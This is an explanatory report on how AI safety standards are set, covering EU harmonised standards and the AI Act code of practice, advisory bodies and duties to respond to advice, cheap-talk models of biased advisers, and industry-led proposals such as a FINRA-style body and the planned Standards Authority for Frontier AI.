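# Consultation, Advisory Bodies and Comply-or-Explain Duties in Setting AI Safety Standards

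## How AI safety standards are made and where outside advice enters

An AI safety standard specifies in writing what an AI developer should do, test or document to keep risk acceptable. Some standards are backed by law and others are voluntary. A standard might require a developer to keep records of its training data, or to build a system so that a person can halt it while it runs. Legislators seldom write such detail into a statute. They state a broad aim, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leave others to work out how a developer shows that it has met the aim. Much of that work is technical, but some of it involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is why people outside the industry want a say.

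### Who writes the standards

Public authorities, standards bodies, and companies and their associations all write AI safety standards. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) make the usual distinction in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* between hard law, which legislatures and executives make, and soft law, which comes mostly from firms, non-profits, standard-setting organisations and industry associations. One dataset they cite lists more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards.

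Among public authorities, the EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets access to education. It also covers providers of general-purpose models, the large models underneath chatbots and many other products. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, maintains a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, and the states supply many of the binding rules, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They add that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute but carry no penalty for organisations that ignore it.

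A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards through committees. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in June 2021. Its main task is to write harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Anyone who follows them is presumed to comply with EU law. The first under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced its publication on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A provider of a high-risk system that implements it is now presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Act relies heavily on harmonised standards. When they ran late, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December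 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the late standards a key factor in that decision.

Companies also write standards for themselves. A frontier AI framework is a published document that sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The developer may show a draft to outsiders, but it chooses which ones. Industry associations publish shared versions of these practices, and a planned industry standards authority would extend this work.

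The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a document drawn up under the AI Act that companies may sign to show how they meet their duties. Article 56 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI supervision, to invite all model providers to help draft the code. Civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Independent experts chaired the work, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed. Signatories with the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also give the AI Office their own safety framework. The code mostly lets these companies choose their tests and safeguards, but they must justify their choices.

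### The stages at which outsiders can act

A standard passes through five stages: somebody sets the agenda, a group drafts the standard, others comment on it, an authority adopts it, and somebody later reviews it. The making of harmonised standards is well documented because a campaign group, Corporate Europe Observatory, complained about it to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Commission described the procedure at length in its reply of February 2026.

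The Commission sets the agenda through a standardisation request to the standards bodies. It issued one for AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025. The request fixes what the committee has to deliver, so an outsider who wants a subject covered should raise it at this stage. Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to consult the national governments' AI Board and "relevant stakeholders" while preparing a request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

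Most of the wording takes shape during drafting, when experts appointed to JTC 21 by national standards bodies write the text in working groups. Seven Commission officials observe without a vote. Four organisations with EU grants represent consumers, small firms, workers and the environment, though the environmental one mostly watches. Taking part requires time and money over several years. Gardhouse and colleagues and the European Commission disagree on much else about this committee, but both name cost and lack of awareness as obstacles for civil society. Helping to draft a code of practice is easier. In September 2025 the AI Office published an open call, *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025), inviting companies, civil society organisations and academics to help write a code on AI-generated content.

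Once a draft exists, any stakeholder can send comments to the standards bodies in a "public enquiry". Because commenting takes little effort, a consultation can attract so many comments that any single one is unlikely to get much attention. Faveri and colleagues counted over 8,700 comments when the White House asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025.

At adoption, the Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request, then either publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal or declines to. The Commission can be strict. In February 2025 a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a route to compliance with Article 17 because it is based on a different understanding of "risk".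 Yet the Commission says it has no power over technical content so long as a standard meets the legal aims. An outsider who persuades the Commission at this stage may be able to get a standard blocked. The committee decides whether to rewrite it, though the Commission can fall back on issuing its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

After publication, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference. A campaign group cannot lodge an objection itself, so it must persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so.

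### Consultation, lobbying and capture

Consultation means asking outsiders for their views before a rule or standard is settled, whether or not the law requires it. An advisory body is a standing group that advises a decision-maker but has no power to decide. A balanced-membership rule spreads seats across interests so that no one group dominates the advice. The AI Act imposes such a rule on its Advisory Forum, but for the committees that draft standards, a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) says only that balanced representation should be "encouraged".

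Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision-maker on the lobbyist's own initiative, usually in private. A company may make the same argument in a consultation, but there the authority invites views, either from everyone or from a chosen list. A lobbyist needs only access, which is easier to get for a firm with an office near the regulator. Consultations normally leave submissions or minutes that others can read and rebut, while a private meeting may leave a diary entry at most. An authority that has asked for views may also owe respondents some account of what it did with their views, but it has no such duty to lobbyists, or to the public about them.

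Some procedures do not fit neatly on one side. JTC 21, for example, has formal members and rules, like a consultation, but its record is closed to the public. Even Commission officials using the committee's internal platform can see only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer or clients. The European Commission holds that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to approved harmonised standards, but it took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures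 transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. A Commission proposal now before the Parliament and the member states would put new transparency duties on those bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

Lobbying can also take place during consultation. As the code of practice neared completion, critics said several leading American developers had privileged access to the drafters. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this accusation, but their paper is not independent confirmation because one of them, Amin Oueslati, co-wrote the article they cite for it.

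A rule-maker is captured when it serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Lobbying may lead to capture, and so may a consultation dominated by one side. Capture is hard to see from outside because an agency might copy a company's wording into a standard to serve that company or because it found the company's argument the best on offer, and the text would be the same either way. The agency's reasons, if it has to give them, are one of the few things that could help an observer tell the difference.

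### Five duties owed to advice

Suppose an advisory body has sent a recommendation to a public authority. What the authority then owes ranges from nothing to obedience.

| Duty | What the authority must do | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| To consider | Weigh the advice before deciding | Deciding without reading it |
| To respond | Publish a reply to each recommendation, whatever the reply says | Silence |
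| To explain departures | Give reasons for not following a recommendation | Refusal without reasons |
| To follow | Do what the advice says | Any other decision |

A separate kind of duty, the duty to consult, requires an authority to ask for advice but does not specify what it must do with the answer. Article 40 imposes a duty of this kind. The article that creates the Advisory Forum, which the Commission published as *Article 67*, lets the Forum give opinions on request but does not oblige anyone to reply.

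A duty to respond to advice is easy to confuse with a duty to explain departures from it. An authority that only has to respond can comply by writing "noted", while one that only has to explain departures can stay silent whenever it agrees with the advice. A law may impose both duties.

"Comply or explain" is the common name for the rule that one must follow a recommendation or standard, or state publicly why not. The duty can fall on a public authority or on a company. A public authority explains to its advisers, to parliament and sometimes to a court why a rule does not contain what the advisers wanted. A company, as in the codes of company law, explains its own conduct under a rule that already exists, mainly to investors or a regulator. A minister who gives a poor explanation may have to defend it in parliament, whereas shareholders may accept a poor explanation if the risk falls on other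 people. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore weak evidence that the other does.

### One recommendation under each duty

In a hypothetical case, a national AI agency is writing a standard for developers of the most capable models. Its advisory body recommends that outside testers examine each new model for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They would do this before the developer uses the model internally, for example to write the company's software.

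The agency, its advisers and the replies below are made up, but the subject is real. The EU code of practice names loss of control as a systemic risk, but companies have until a model goes on the market to report on it, and by then they may have used it internally for months. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, which included questions about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

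If the agency has no duty to respond to advice, it can publish a standard that doesn't mention internal use without explaining why. Readers can't tell whether the agency rejected the idea of covering it, overlooked the idea, or let a developer talk it out of the idea in a private meeting. If the advice is unpublished, readers won't even know that anyone suggested it.

Under a duty to consider, the agency adds a line saying that it took its advisers' views into account. The public learns that the agency received the advice but cannot see how much weight it gave that advice. Only an inquiry or a court with access to the files could find out whether anyone weighed it.

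A duty to respond requires an agency to publish a dated reply to a specific recommendation, but not to give its reasons. Suppose advisers recommend requiring outside testing, and the agency replies that it does not plan to do so at present. The public then knows that the advisers asked for it and that the agency declined. Journalists and members of parliament can question the agency about its decision, and next year's advisers can cite the reply.

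Under a duty to explain departures, the agency has to give its reasons. It might write that only four organisations in the country can run such tests, that testing would delay internal use by six weeks, and that giving outsiders access would make theft of the model more likely. Other people can check these claims. A university laboratory may say that it could also do the work, and a security engineer may propose testing on the developer's premises. Readers can also compare the reasons with the developers' submissions, where those are public. If the duty is loosely worded, the agency could technically comply by writing only that the measure would be "disproportionate", but the public would learn hardly more from this than from a bare refusal.

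If the agency has a duty to follow its advisers' recommendation, outside testing goes into the standard. The public may learn less about the merits of that testing than it would from a reasoned refusal, because the agency no longer has to argue for its decision. The advisers in effect make the rules, so it matters who appoints them, who pays them and who can overrule them, as it would for a regulator.

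The other form of comply or explain applies if the agency accepts the advice but lets companies either arrange an outside test before internal use or publish their reason for not doing so. A developer might then announce that it relied on its own staff because no outside tester had the right security clearance. The public would learn that this company used the model without an outside test, and why, information that no reply from the agency would have contained.

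Disagreements about how to set AI safety standards are mostly about three questions, all of which the invented case raises. The first is who is heard, which here means whether the advisory body included anyone who would think to ask about internal use, and whether a rule about who sits on it would have made that more likely. The second is whether consultation changes the text, since an agency can hear everyone and still publish its original draft. The third is whether an authority or a company must explain its decisions in public, and whether having to do so changes what it decides.

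## The case for balanced advisory bodies that must be answered

In April 2026 thirty organisations and five individuals wrote to the head of the EU's AI Office about the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which still did not exist seven months after applications had closed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group, coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the European Disability Forum. The letter, reproduced in full in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026), explains why outsiders want a standing advisory body when they can already answer consultations and ask for meetings.

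The signatories welcome ad hoc consultation, but they say few groups can make good use of it. Without the Forum, the AI Office and the national governments' AI Board settle most questions between themselves, including which systems count as high-risk. Anyone who wants to influence them needs contacts, knowledge of the institutions and an office near Brussels, and groups that work with the people most exposed to AI's harms often lack all of these. A standing body would meet on known dates, so a charity with insecure grant funding could plan its staff time. It would also bring companies and campaigners together, so each would hear what the other tells officials. Economic theory supports this last benefit best, though the letter mentions it only briefly.

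Other groups have asked for other parts of this design. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) defines balance as a membership in which no category of interest dominates the advice. ECNL has a stake in this, since one of its staff now sits on the Forum. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) called for formal, funded channels for consumer groups, trade unions and charities to take part in regulators' work. It also called for a formal, preferably public, process for the government to respond when regulators report an AI risk that existing rules handle badly.

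A California bill would have let the governor appoint five of the seven members of a new AI standards commission. The advocacy group Encode asked for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share, so that no single branch of government had undue influence, and the bill's author agreed to give each chamber one appointment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That commission would have written standards itself, but the argument applies equally to advisory bodies, because an authority that chooses all its own advisers can choose mild critics.

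Together, these documents point towards a coherent position: people with opposed interests should sit on one standing body, no single office should appoint them all, the poorer members should get money to take part, and the authority should publish its reasons when it departs from their advice. None of the documents includes all four measures. The April letter, for instance, does not call for the AI Office to answer the Forum's advice. The argument relies heavily on the duty to publish reasons, which is the measure the campaigners have spelled out least.

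### What an authority can learn from one biased adviser

The theoretical case starts from the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose the best strictness for a testing rule lies between 0 and 1. The adviser knows the best value, while the authority knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The authority's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it picks and the best value. The adviser's loss is calculated the same way, but from a point higher than the best value by a small amount b, the adviser's bias. This adviser could be a campaign group that wants somewhat stricter rules than the authority does. Reversing the scale gives the same results for a company that wants looser rules.

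The adviser faces no direct penalty for anything it says, and the authority can neither check the advice nor commit in advance to how it will respond. Economists call this "cheap talk". Exact honesty cannot last under these conditions, because if the authority believed every figure, the adviser would add b to each one. The authority would expect this and discount the figures, and the adviser would then inflate them further. Only vaguer statements remain credible, such as "low" or "fairly high". Crawford and Sobel proved that in their model the adviser always, in effect, reports only which interval the best value lies in. With the losses described here, the authority then picks the middle of that interval.

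The size of the bias limits how many intervals there can be. At the boundary between two intervals the adviser must be indifferent between the two rules that would result, or it would report the neighbouring interval instead. In lecture notes for a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that this condition makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4b. If the first has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be more than zero, N different messages are possible only if

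2N(N−1)b < 1.

Dean (2017), in another set of lecture notes called *Cheap Talk*, derives an equivalent limit.

With a bias of 0.05, the adviser can convey at most three messages, because three give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four give 1.2. The boundaries between the intervals are at about 0.133 and 0.467. Even this crude advice cuts the authority's expected loss from 0.083, with no advice, to 0.016. The lowest interval is much shorter than the others, so an adviser that favours strict rules is most informative when it says a light rule is enough. By the same reasoning, a company that favours light rules is most informative when it admits that a strict one is necessary.

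With a bias of 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, which fails the test. That leaves only one message, and an adviser who always sends the same message tells the authority nothing, so the authority sets the rule at 0.5, as it would have without advice.

Real advisers probably do better than this. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), subjects passed on less information as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but consistently more than the theory allows. The result for a bias of 0.25 also depends on the adviser speaking only once. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues found in *Straight Talk* (2017) that a longer conversation improves the outcome for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35. This is one reason to prefer a standing body to a single call for comments.

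Two further exceptions matter for AI. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that an adviser may be credible about which of two risks is larger even when it would not be credible about the size of either. A developer that wants lighter rules overall might thus be worth hearing on whether cyberattacks or biological weapons deserve more testing. The second exception, which the survey also covers, is information that the adviser can prove. A pianist can show that she plays at least this well by playing, but she cannot show that she plays no better, because she may be holding back. Similarly, a developer can demonstrate that its model has a dangerous ability, but a poor performance does not rule one out, so the authority has to rely on the developer's word or ask somebody else.

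### When a second adviser helps

Consulting a second adviser does not always help. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds one to the model. Both advisers know the best value. They speak in turn and in public, and then the authority decides.

If two advisers are biased in the same direction, the authority gains nothing by adding the more biased one, and may even lose. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the advisers have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. The first adviser alone could send four messages, and the authority's expected loss would be about 0.008. With both advisers, the equilibrium in the paper also has four intervals, but the top one covers two-thirds of the scale, and the expected loss works out at about 0.025. In this model, an authority that has heard one trade association or campaign group learns nothing from a second of the same kind with a stronger bias in the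 same direction.

Advisers with opposed biases help, and they can do so even when each would reveal nothing alone. In that case, together they reveal the exact value over part of the range. Roughly, an adviser who exaggerates knows that an opponent with the same facts will speak next and would gladly object. But the opponent also has reasons to mislead, so one exchange never brings out the whole truth. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan showed that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may lead to full disclosure.

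At least one adviser's preferences must be fairly close to the authority's, because two "extremists" reveal nothing, whether the authority hears them separately or together. On this model, an AI advisory body made up only of people who want a ban and people who want no rules would be useless. Wolitzky describes a cruder device that avoids some of these difficulties, in which the authority responds to disagreement between the advisers by doing something they both hate. He doubts that this is always realistic, and an AI agency could hardly threaten to publish a standard that nobody wants.

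In the model, balanced membership has a more exact meaning than usual: seats must go to people who want different things. A large developer, a start-up association and a university laboratory funded by the developer would fill three categories in a membership rule, yet they might all want the same outcome. The advisers should also be able to hear and answer each other, which is what the April letter meant by shared dialogue. In separate private meetings, no adviser has to face a rebuttal from someone who knows the subject.

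However, two assumptions in Krishna and Morgan's model fit AI badly. The first is that advisers are equally well informed, whereas a developer knows far more about its unreleased AI systems than any charity does. An opponent who lacks the facts can object to everything or to nothing, and the authority learns little either way. The second is that everyone knows each adviser's bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that large companies fund all or most of the work of some civil society organisations, whose positions may therefore not be independent. If the authority mistakes such a group for an opponent of industry, it will wrongly treat the group's agreement with industry as strong evidence. A balanced-membership rule therefore needs to be paired with disclosure of funding.

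### A seat as a guard against capture

Unlike the arguments so far, the argument from capture does not assume that the authority wants the best rule and lacks only information. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) describes how policymakers who rely on industry for data and cooperation become easier for industry to influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the same danger in Britain in 2023, when the government got its understanding of AI development largely from AI companies and had little analysis of its own.

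*Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, proposes a remedy for a dilemma in regulation. A regulator that deals with the same firms for years can build trust and settle problems without going to court, but this closeness also lets the firms win the regulator over. The usual ways to prevent such capture are to limit officials' discretion, make one agency cover several industries, or rotate staff. All of these disrupt the relationship, so they reduce cooperation along with capture. The disruption could be especially harmful in AI, since an agency that has managed to hire a few people who understand the most capable models will not want to move them to another field.

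Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship but add a public interest group as a third party, with enough power to notice a bad bargain and object. The idea has had some influence. The Tobin Project, an American research organisation, produced a book on preventing capture, and its conclusion lists consumer empowerment programmes tied to regulators among the defences.

Critics doubt that the third party will behave as hoped. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their scheme is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. A law review article, *Empowering Stakeholders*, accepts that giving such groups a role can work, but only if the issue is local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream can shut out the fringe. AI safety standards are far from a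 local issue. Shutting out the fringe also conflicts with the April letter's aim of bringing in perspectives that officials seldom hear.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to advisory bodies. *Empowering Stakeholders* deals with schemes in which the groups must work out a regulatory solution together, whereas advisers can disagree in public and still be useful. But an advisory body offers less protection than Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, because they wanted public interest groups to have regulatory powers and advisers have none. A captured authority can hear the advice and then do what the industry wants. The duty to explain departures from the advice is meant to make up for this weakness.

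### How a duty to give reasons is meant to work

A simple inequality shows the idea. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for an AI body. An authority departs from advice when

G > C + pL.

Here G is what the authority gains by departing, C is the effort of writing out its reasons, p is the chance that somebody publicly shows those reasons to be bad, and L is what the authority would then lose, for example in reputation or in a hostile parliamentary hearing. Without any duty to explain, C is zero and p is close to zero, so almost any gain is enough to make departing worthwhile.

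The advisers to the invented agency described earlier want outside testers to examine each model before the developer uses it internally. In this example, the agency would gain 10 by refusing and lose 40 if it were exposed.

| The agency's position | C | p | C + pL | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons, set out in detail | 3 | 0.05 | 5 | Departs from the advice |
| Bad reasons, set out in detail | 3 | 0.30 | 15 | Follows the advice |
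| Bad reasons, hidden behind boilerplate | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | Departs from the advice |

In the first two rows, the duty works as its supporters hope. An agency with good reasons to depart from the advice can do so with little extra work. An agency that departs to please a developer has to invent a specific reason, which outsiders may then disprove. The duty therefore discourages bad departures much more than good ones, which a duty to follow the advice could not do. But when a departure would be right and the gain is smaller than C, a busy agency may accept poor advice to avoid the paperwork. The quality of the advice therefore matters more under this duty than without it.

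Boilerplate defeats the scheme because it lowers both C and p. A reply that says only "disproportionate" takes no effort to write and gives nobody a fact to check, so the agency's calculation is almost the same as if it had no duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw a similar weakness in a proposal that British regulators should "have regard" to a set of AI principles. It pointed out that a regulator could meet such a duty simply by stating that it had considered them. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set measures and to publish data that others could use to check that progress.

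The same approach would suit replies to advice. A law could require the authority to answer each recommendation separately and to publish the evidence it relied on, both of which raise p. Publication alone is not enough, because someone has to read the reply and know enough to see what is wrong with it. The advisers are the obvious people to do this, since they know the subject and remember what they asked for, and some of them will be unhappy with the reply. Balanced membership and the duty to answer therefore support each other, because a body with opposed members is likely to include someone who wants to find fault with the authority's reasons, whichever way it decides.

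### Objections to the theory

Advisers may limit their advice to what the authority will accept. A body that reports each year how many of its recommendations the authority adopted can improve its record by asking for less, and a duty to reply makes adoptions easier to count. Krishna and Morgan describe related work by Ottaviani and Sorensen, whose experts care only about turning out to be right. When such experts are consulted one after another, they may ignore what they know and go along with the others. Wanting to have advice accepted is a different motive but could easily have the same effect. In the inequality, a recommendation that asks for little makes G small, so the authority follows it and both the authority and the advisers look good, while the standard hardly changes. Shared appointments of the kind Encode asked for would help, since members would depend less on the authority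 for their next term. A right to publish dissents would also help. Neither removes the incentive to ask for less, so a high acceptance rate is poor evidence that an advisory body has influence.

Members also have unequal resources. A large developer can send a specialist to every working group, while a disability charity may have one person for all of technology policy. Equal seats do not correct this, and having many working groups makes it worse. Supporters of advisory bodies know this. The April letter describes a constrained and uncertain funding environment, and the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for ringfenced money. It cited Open Banking, a British scheme for sharing bank customers' data, which won praise for appointing civil society members to its expert groups but criticism for not funding their participation. Public money would let more groups attend and prepare, but it would not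 give them a developer's knowledge of its own models. For that they would need access to test results or the models themselves, and the April letter does not request either.

Campaigners worry most that a seat may lend legitimacy without bringing influence. ECNL asks whether the Forum will be treated by the Commission as "box-ticking" and whether it will become one more lobbying avenue for AI businesses. Cheap-talk theory gives them reason to worry. *Signaling Games* explains that there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser's words carry no information and the authority ignores them, even if the two want the same thing. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, and setting up a forum does not rule this outcome out. Meanwhile, the authority can point to the list of members when accused of listening only to industry, and the groups on that list have spent time they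 could have used to campaign from outside.

Supporters can reply that a duty to explain departures from advice makes a seat more useful, because members can hold a published refusal against the authority. But this reply works only where such a duty exists. The AI Act obliges nobody to answer the Forum, so this objection applies fully to the groups that have joined it.

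## The case for standards led by industry

An advisory body lets AI companies contribute knowledge to a standard that someone else writes. Supporters of industry-led standards would rather have the companies write it, because the companies know the most about the models, can start immediately and can afford the testing. These supporters disagree about how closely a government should supervise the work, and about whether a new body of leading developers or existing standards bodies should do it.

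### Knowledge, speed and money

A developer can observe a model from the start of training, while most outsiders see it only on release. The cheap-talk model, in which a biased adviser can give only crude advice, provides a reason to let the developer set the rule rather than just advise on it. If a company with a bias of b towards looser rules chooses the rule, it uses everything it knows, and the rule is too loose by exactly b. The authority's loss is then b². The authority does better if it sets a minimum strictness and leaves the company free to choose above that. The best minimum is b, on a scale from 0 to 1, which reduces the expected loss to b² − 4b³/3.

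| Who decides | Expected loss, bias 0.05 | Expected loss, bias 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Authority, after the company's advice | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Company, without limits | 0.0025 | 0.063 |
| Company, above a minimum | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

When the bias is small, letting the company choose is about six times better than asking for its advice, and supervision adds almost nothing. When the bias is large, the minimum removes a third of the loss. Past a bias of about 0.29, an authority that knows nothing does better by guessing than by letting the company choose. Much of the disagreement over industry-led standards is therefore about how far the companies' interests differ from the public's, which nobody has measured.

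The model also assumes that the company knows the right answer. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, concedes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) that nobody knows for sure what will happen next and that even the experts disagree. If he is right, developers know far more than outsiders about what an AI model can do today, but their lead may be much smaller on the long-run risks that worry people most.

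The argument from speed has some recent support. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In Europe, more than five years passed between the founding of the joint committee on AI and its first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Hassabis wants to update tests perhaps every quarter, which is faster than either process could manage.

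Testing is also expensive because it takes scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power, and Hassabis expects industry to pay for most of it. The expense is a stronger reason for industry to fund testing than to control it, since a government could charge developers a fee and hire the testers itself.

### Hassabis's proposal for a supervised body

Hassabis proposes a US standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for them under the oversight of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would also have federal oversight, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

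The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had published it openly. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and could also cover deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

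Hassabis wants developers to help design the early tests, but he wants the body to build its own tests later and keep them secret. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, on purpose or by accident, and a pass would then prove little.

The proposal won support quickly. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations write that, within three days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

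Hassabis reserves no seats on the body for consumers, workers or the people most exposed to AI's harms. He writes that society as a whole must settle the larger questions about AI, such as how an economy without scarcity would work. But he treats the thresholds as a technical matter, although they also determine how much risk the public will bear. He also doesn't ask the body to publish its reasons for passing a model, so outsiders would depend on federal officials to notice a lenient decision.

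### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis told Axios he hoped a body would be at work within months, ideally before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The federal part of the plan soon stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had objected in public. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

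The companies have announced very little about what they did next. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

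The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Sources summarised in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* said it would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what the developers' existing voluntary promises mean in practice and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The power to approve auditors could matter most, because an auditor who needs the Authority's approval has a reason not to upset the companies behind it.

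The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the Authority to add tests. They may well be right about the resources, but they represent companies that would gain influence if their own body were the main tester.

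For chief executive, the group had considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on the list for chair. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of the research non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the group had not yet approached some of these people. The names suggest that the companies want credibility with both parties in Washington. The Authority's independence would depend more on who can dismiss its leaders and cut its budget than on who those leaders are.

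No account explains what the Authority could do to a company that ignored its standards. 李 quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier association that the same three companies founded with Microsoft. This person doubted that such bodies solve the problem and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

### The case for established standards bodies

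The California Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, two trade associations, would instead have industry lead through established standards bodies, which can call on thousands of experts. Three companies would find it harder to steer a committee at one of these bodies than one they had founded themselves. Such a committee also includes firms that build products on other companies' models and will be affected by the resulting standard.

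This version, which relies on large committees, gives up much of the speed that makes industry leadership attractive, as the late European standards show. Involving many experts does not guarantee a usable text either. A large committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the European Commission turned down for Article 17 of the AI Act. Supporters of industry-led standards sometimes claim both speed and breadth, but so far the small groups of developers that work quickly have lacked the breadth of the large committees.

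### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about the Authority, President Trump and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI. It is two pages long, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four points:

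1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

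The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is close to what the Authority is for.

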